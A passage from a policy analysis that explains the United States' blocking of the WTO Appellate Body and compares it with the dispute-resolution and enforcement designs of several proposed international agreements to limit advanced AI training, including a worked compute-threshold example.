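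The United States also added national security to its demands later. No WTO panel had ruled on the security exception before April 2019, almost two years after the United States began refusing all appointments. But national security is now the clearest American demand. The Biden and second Trump administrations both made it in writing and proposed specific legal text.

The breadth of a security carve-out makes it a difficult basis for a settlement. The United States has applied the exception to steel from Norway, a NATO ally, and Shaw testified that the current administration relies on it extensively. If each government decides for itself what counts as security, a government that wants to protect an industry can call its tariff a security measure and prevent the tribunal from reviewing it. Biden's offer of non-violation complaints would have made this easier for other countries to accept,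 because they could still have responded to the loss of trade.

### Hostility to international courts

Some American statements suggest that no international tribunal would be acceptable. On 24 February 2026, the day the United States blocked appointments for the 95th time, Trump's trade representative, Jamieson Greer, gave a speech to law students called *Don't Let International Law Get In the Way of Peace and Prosperity* (2026). The July 2025 statement described dispute settlement as a way to help members resolve particular disputes among themselves, not to make rules. Many American officials plainly dislike letting a ruling in one case govern the next.

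But a general dislike of courts does not fit the longer record. The United States demanded binding rulings in the 1980s and then brought more than 120 cases. As late as September 2025 it told the DSB that it had been among the system's most active users. Biden's officials worked for two years on reforms and offered a plan for appeals, though others thought it too weak. If hostility to courts were decisive, the United States would have refused to discuss any appeal, which describes the second Trump administration better than Biden's.

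### The low cost of saying no

The veto does the United States very little harm. Its delegate objects once a month, the other members express regret, and they move on to other business. No member has responded by forcing a vote. Most American trade still benefits from WTO rules that other governments follow without litigation.

Shaw told the subcommittee that the United States could "accept the status quo" and use the WTO for technical discussions and a basic set of rules, which she thought particularly useful to farmers. She was talking mainly about the failure of negotiations, arguing that because members could no longer agree on new rules, China and others could not use the WTO to restrict American policy further. The same reasoning applies to dispute settlement, since judges who cannot issue binding rulings cannot add restrictions either.

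Both parties also have policies to protect. A working Appellate Body could have ruled against Trump's metals tariffs, which Biden kept, and against the bonus for American-made parts in Biden's climate law, which Trump's officials defended. A president who restored the Appellate Body would risk an early defeat over a policy that voters knew about. The benefits, such as more reliable treatment for American exporters in future disputes, would come later and attract less attention.

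The United States also loses from the veto. In 2023 a panel ruled against the tariffs that China had imposed in retaliation for the American metals tariffs, but China appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case, so the ruling did not take effect. An administration that valued such victories would mind this more than one that thinks winning cases achieves little.

The rulings on trade remedies, and the lack of any way to reverse them, explain why the United States started blocking appointments better than the mild consequences of blocking do. Every government has always been able to block appointments with little harm to itself, but none had used the power to close the tribunal. Once the tribunal had closed, each new president had to decide whether to reopen it, and the reasons for leaving it shut had grown to include China, national security and the policies of both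 parties. This also explains why concessions on procedure have achieved so little. They answered complaints about how the judges behaved but did not make a closed tribunal any more harmful to Washington.

If this is right, better drafting alone will not produce a settlement. An administration would have to want something that only binding rulings could deliver, such as reliable enforcement against countries that block American exports. The other members would also have to accept a weaker tribunal than the one they lost, probably with a broad exception for security. They have less reason to accept one as more of them join the substitute appeal system.

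## How a tribunal for an international AI agreement might fare

Several groups have drafted international agreements to keep governments and companies from building dangerous AI systems. Any such agreement would need a way to decide whether a country had broken it. The drafts mostly give that decision to governments or officials under their control, rather than to independent judges like those of the Appellate Body.

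### Who would decide under the proposed agreements

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that studies the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards such systems. Members would ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

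An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the coalition by consensus (Article III). A technical body under a Director-General would track AI chips and check training runs, but either Council member could veto its decisions.

A country that suspected a violation would notify the accused country, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the charge and five days to explain itself (Article XI). If the explanation did not settle the matter, the accuser could take it to the Council. The Council could order closer monitoring, make a violator give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It could also recommend "Protective Actions", which range from sabotage by hacking to military strikes on data centres (Article XII).

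As a last resort, a country with credible evidence of a violation could also take Protective Actions on its own, and the Council would review them afterwards. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines in the hope that countries would wait for a ruling, but they concede that no agreement can stop a country from doing what it thinks its security requires. WTO members, by contrast, promised not to enforce the rules on their own judgment.

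The draft also makes no exception to the consensus rule when a Council member is accused, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself, as a losing government could under the GATT.

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, set the same ceiling of 10²⁴ operations but proposed no tribunal. Countries that disagreed about the treaty would consult each other and settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice (Article XII). Parties to the treaty would report suspected builders of highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. Miotti left the creation of an enforcement agency to later talks.

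*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, proposes a general treaty with more specific protocols attached. Under the protocol on safety, an "Adjudicator" would hear disputes between countries and recommend remedies or penalties to a political council, which would decide on enforcement. This resembles the GATT, where a panel's report had no legal force until governments adopted it. The weight of the Adjudicator's findings would depend on the council's voting rule, which the plan leaves open.

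*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes enforcement through trade instead of a court. An International AI Organization would certify countries whose regulators met agreed safety standards. Other countries would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries and could stop selling advanced chips to those countries. A country might have to apply these restrictions to keep its own certificate, which would give it a reason to enforce them even when doing so was inconvenient.

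An uncertified country could challenge the import bans at the WTO. Trager and colleagues think the bans would probably be lawful, provided they reduced the danger and no milder measure would do. In the shrimp–turtle case, the United States kept out shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boats had used turtle-safe nets. A careful AI company in an uncertified country would be in much the same position, since the proposed organization would certify countries and not companies. The United States solved that problem by loosening its rules, and the same might work here. But a government that lost such a case today could appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members, and the uncertified country might never get a binding answer.

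### The WTO as a model, and China's new organization

Some writers on AI still cite the WTO as a model. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by Chinese and foreign experts for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, credits the WTO with binding arbitration. It recommends drawing on the WTO's experience to design "transparent, impartial, and enforceable" procedures for AI disputes. The passage does not mention that the Appellate Body had by then been closed for almost six years.

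China has meanwhile founded an AI organization of its own. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the founders. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) summarizes the agreement's stated aims as promoting cooperation and keeping AI beneficial, safe and fair. The summary mentions no procedure for disputes, but the agreement may still have one.

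Eight days after the signing, the legal scholar Jianyun Huang argued in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that the organization should be able to set binding standards, monitor compliance and resolve disputes. His proposal goes beyond what the signatories accepted. Huang wants the organization to start with a general convention and add obligations through later protocols, because countries with different interests often reach deadlock.

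### Five points of comparison

The table compares the Appellate Body with the four proposals that set out institutions or treaty text. "Open" means the drafters left the point to be decided later.

| | Appellate Body | Scher and colleagues | Miotti | Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Trager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges, and who appoints them | Seven members; all WTO governments must agree | The US and Chinese governments, by consensus | Nobody; the countries negotiate | An Adjudicator; appointment open | A certifying body; its board might use weighted votes, permanent seats or consensus |
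| Vacant seats | Stay empty until every government agrees | None on the Council; both governments must agree on a Director-General | No seats to fill | Open | Open |
| Who can correct a ruling | Three-fourths of WTO members, by an official interpretation | The Council, if both governments agree | No rulings to correct | The political council decides what to enforce | Open |
| What a loser suffers | Loss of trade equal to the harm | Monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions or attack | No set penalty | Penalties that the council chooses | Loss of AI markets and chip supplies |
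| How a country leaves | Six months' notice | Twelve months' notice, after which it may not keep large groups of AI chips | Six months' notice, with reasons | Open | Open; it would lose access to certified markets |

In Scher and colleagues' draft, governments would sit on the Executive Council, so it would have no judges whose terms could expire. But the Director-General would serve a four-year term, renewable once, like an Appellate Body member. The United States and China would both have to agree on the appointment, and the draft has no fallback if they don't, so either could leave the post empty. The coalition would then lose the only official who could change the training limits immediately in an emergency. Such a change would last 30 days unless the Council extended it.

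Correcting a mistake would be much easier than at the WTO. The two Council members could together reverse a decision or amend the agreement, and the amendment would bind every other country in the coalition. WTO members are better protected against changes they have not accepted. Strom Thurmond feared that small countries would outvote the United States at the WTO, but under this draft they would have no vote.

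Penalties under an AI agreement would also differ from those at the WTO. The United States could pay Brazil to tolerate illegal cotton subsidies because the harm fell on Brazilian farmers and money could compensate them. If a training run endangers everyone, the violator has no single victim to compensate. Severe penalties would give a government more reason to obey a ruling, but also more reason to prevent the tribunal from issuing one. The United States closed the Appellate Body even though the most it could lose from a ruling was trade.

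Defenders of the WTO told Congress in 1994 that the United States could always leave. That reassurance would be weak under Scher and colleagues' draft. A departing country would have to move its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to places the Council approved, or permanently disable them. Other countries could still attack its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues justify these terms by arguing that one country's departure could set off a race. They also acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions.

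Under certification, a country could leave more easily, but its departure might do more harm to the agreement. Trager and colleagues warn that if a few of the largest markets quit, others might also stop enforcing the trade restrictions, and the scheme could collapse. The Appellate Body's closure did less damage, since many WTO members now use a substitute among themselves.

### A training run just over the limit

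An invented case shows how differently the WTO's procedure and Scher and colleagues' draft would work. A company gets approval to train a model for 30 days on 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. It tells the inspectors that the chips will run at 38% of that speed. On the 20th day another government, which has been watching the site's electricity use, says that they are running at 40%. The totals for the full 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, would be:

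- At 38%: 1,000 × 989 trillion × 0.38 × 2,592,000 ≈ 0.97 × 10²⁴ operations
- At 40%: 1,000 × 989 trillion × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁴ operations

If the accuser is right, the run will pass the limit on its last day.

Under the WTO timetable, the accused government would have 30 days to begin consultations, and the company would have finished its model by then. A ruling that survived an appeal would come about 15 or 16 months after the complaint, and permission to retaliate more than a year after that. Today the loser could also stop the case by appealing. A ruling that did take effect would apply only to the future. That works for a tariff, which a government can lift, but the company would already have its model and could have copied it many times.

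Under the AI draft, the accused government would have to explain itself by the 25th day. If the Council then agreed at once to an inspection, the country would have 24 hours to open the site. Inspectors might arrive on the 26th day, in time to measure the chips' speed and stop the run. Both the accuser and the accused would first have to approve the inspectors.

Scher and colleagues set deadlines for the earlier steps but none for the Council's own ruling, so the case could wait indefinitely for the most important decision. The United States and China might well agree quickly if the company were Canadian, but if it were American, the United States could refuse to approve the inspection and then refuse to find a violation.

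China could then consider acting alone. Under the draft, anyone who breaks the training limits without the technical body's permission is presumed to be trying to create superintelligence, which is the ground for Protective Actions. A run 3% over the limit would raise the same presumption as one a thousand times over it. Any response would have to be necessary and proportionate, and attacking a data centre over a 3% excess would surely fail that test. But the Council would judge the attack only afterwards, and China could block a finding against itself. When the losing side in a WTO dispute blocks a ruling, the other side may raise tariffs without permission, but under this agreement it might resort to cyberattacks or missile strikes.

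The dispute in this case is about a fact that good instruments could measure. It would become a question of law if the chips did run at 38% but the company had also used 3% as much computing as the main run on trial runs to choose its settings. Counting the trials would bring the total to just over 10²⁴. The draft's definition of a training run includes "large-scale" searches for settings, so somebody would have to decide whether these trials were large enough to count.

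### Why accusations of overreach could return

The Appellate Body's history shows that the United States became angry when rulings gave a definite meaning to words that governments had left vague or had understood differently. Any lesson for AI is an inference from this one case, in which one country turned against one tribunal over trade. The case cannot show how often governments reject international judges, or how they would behave if they thought their survival was at stake.

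The AI drafts contain many such words. Scher and colleagues would ban activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that capability. Miotti would prohibit "other forms of highly dangerous" AI without saying how dangerous they must be. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would forbid systems whose risk to the world is "unacceptable". If scientists disagreed about that risk, regulators would rely on the most cautious reasonable estimate. A government that lost a case on such an estimate could easily say that the judges had made up the rule.

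Numerical limits would help a tribunal, but governments could still dispute how to count. In the zeroing dispute, they fought for years over which sales to include. Two of the AI drafts already count computing operations differently. Miotti counts them in 32-bit arithmetic, while Scher and colleagues use the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number, whichever is higher. The same training run could therefore have different totals under two treaties with the same limit.

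Models trained within the limit would also become more capable as the technology improved. According to research that Scher and colleagues cite, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations after three years would match one that used 27 times as many at the start. Their draft would restrict the research behind this progress, but they expect some of it to continue.

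Someone would have to keep lowering the limit. If officials could do it alone, the United States could complain that Congress never approved the rules, as it has about the Appellate Body. If every government had to agree, the limit might stay where it was while the danger grew. The 30-day emergency power is a compromise that only postpones the choice between officials and governments.

Secrecy would make rulings harder to defend. In a WTO case the main evidence is usually a published law or an official decision. In an AI case it might be a satellite image, an intercepted message or the word of an informer. According to Trager and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, lets few staff see such material, has them sign nondisclosure agreements, and allows governments to brief its head privately. These precautions encourage governments to share intelligence,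 but a country that lost a case because of evidence it could not see would have good reason to distrust the result. A national body like the review commission Dole proposed could not easily check the ruling.

National security would be an even greater difficulty. The United States wants a WTO exception under which each government would judge its own security measures. That exception might cover a limited number of trade measures, but almost everything in an agreement on advanced AI would concern security, so the same exception would leave a tribunal with very little to decide.

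### Why an AI tribunal might last longer

The WTO is deadlocked partly because many members benefit from the rulings the United States dislikes. An AI agreement among a few countries could avoid this problem. Two governments that regretted a decision could bargain directly, perhaps trading a stricter rule on chips for a looser one on inspections.

A small agreement would have fewer members to keep it going if one left. The WTO's substitute appeal system works without the United States because its participants still gain from trading with one another. An AI agreement could not continue if either the United States or China left. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped advancing AI, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, they estimated that companies elsewhere would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

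A shared danger might give members a stronger reason to cooperate than trade does. Closing the Appellate Body did the United States little harm. But if American leaders believed that a Chinese training run could kill everyone, they would want a trustworthy way to find out about it, and they would know that China might stop accepting inspections if the United States stopped. Blocking the tribunal would then endanger the country that blocked it.

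This argument depends on leaders believing in the danger. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. A government that expected to control superintelligence might see it as an opportunity as well as a threat, and would gain more from cheating than any country has gained from a tariff. Trager and colleagues also point out that the major powers' common interest in keeping nuclear weapons from others helped the nuclear agency, and that their interests in AI differ more.

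An AI tribunal could also be limited to reporting facts, leaving governments to interpret the treaty and decide the penalty. Much of the trouble at the WTO came from interpretation, while many AI cases might depend on how many chips a country had and what it did with them. Scher and colleagues chose numerical limits partly to avoid arguments over wording. Such a tribunal would have little opportunity to build up precedent, and so could avoid one of the main American complaints about the Appellate Body.

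The GATT offers some support for this arrangement, since its members settled most of their disputes even though the losing side could veto a ruling. A published finding that a country had trained a forbidden model might put similar pressure on its government. But GATT disputes were about goods such as pasta and citrus, and a government could wait years for one to end without much danger. The GATT's record is therefore little guide to whether a country would wait for diplomacy while a rival finished a model it feared.

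The separation of facts from law would probably be incomplete. Scher and colleagues have their technical body decide which research the agreement restricts and revise those categories as AI changes, so its staff would make rules as well as measure things. The veto held by the United States and China would protect those two countries from unwelcome rules, but not the others.

### American policy

Before 2025 the United States joined nonbinding international efforts on AI safety. In 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments, including China's, recognized serious risks from AI and called for cooperation. It then helped set up a network of government institutes that test advanced models.

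The Trump administration has opposed international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. He repeated the point at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The news reports do not list the United States among the founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

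While it lasts, this position rules out a tribunal with authority over American AI companies, but it still allows agreements between governments. The United States and China agreed in 2024 to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, without creating a court. Scher and colleagues describe a possible path beginning with similar steps, such as a joint declaration by the two presidents and a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. Certification might also be easier for the United States to accept than a court. Trager and colleagues note that it would not require a treaty giving an international body new powers, because each country would enforce the standards through its own laws. The United States already does something similar in aviation, making its own safety assessments of other countries alongside those of the UN's aviation agency.

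A later president who wanted a binding agreement would probably still need Congress, either for a treaty or for laws to carry it out. The 1994 debate would be a poor guide, because supporters of the WTO could say that no ruling would change American law and that the country could leave on six months' notice. Anyone supporting Scher and colleagues' draft would have to defend the possibility that an American company might have to surrender its chips, and the fact that leaving would not restore the country's freedom to build the AI it wanted.
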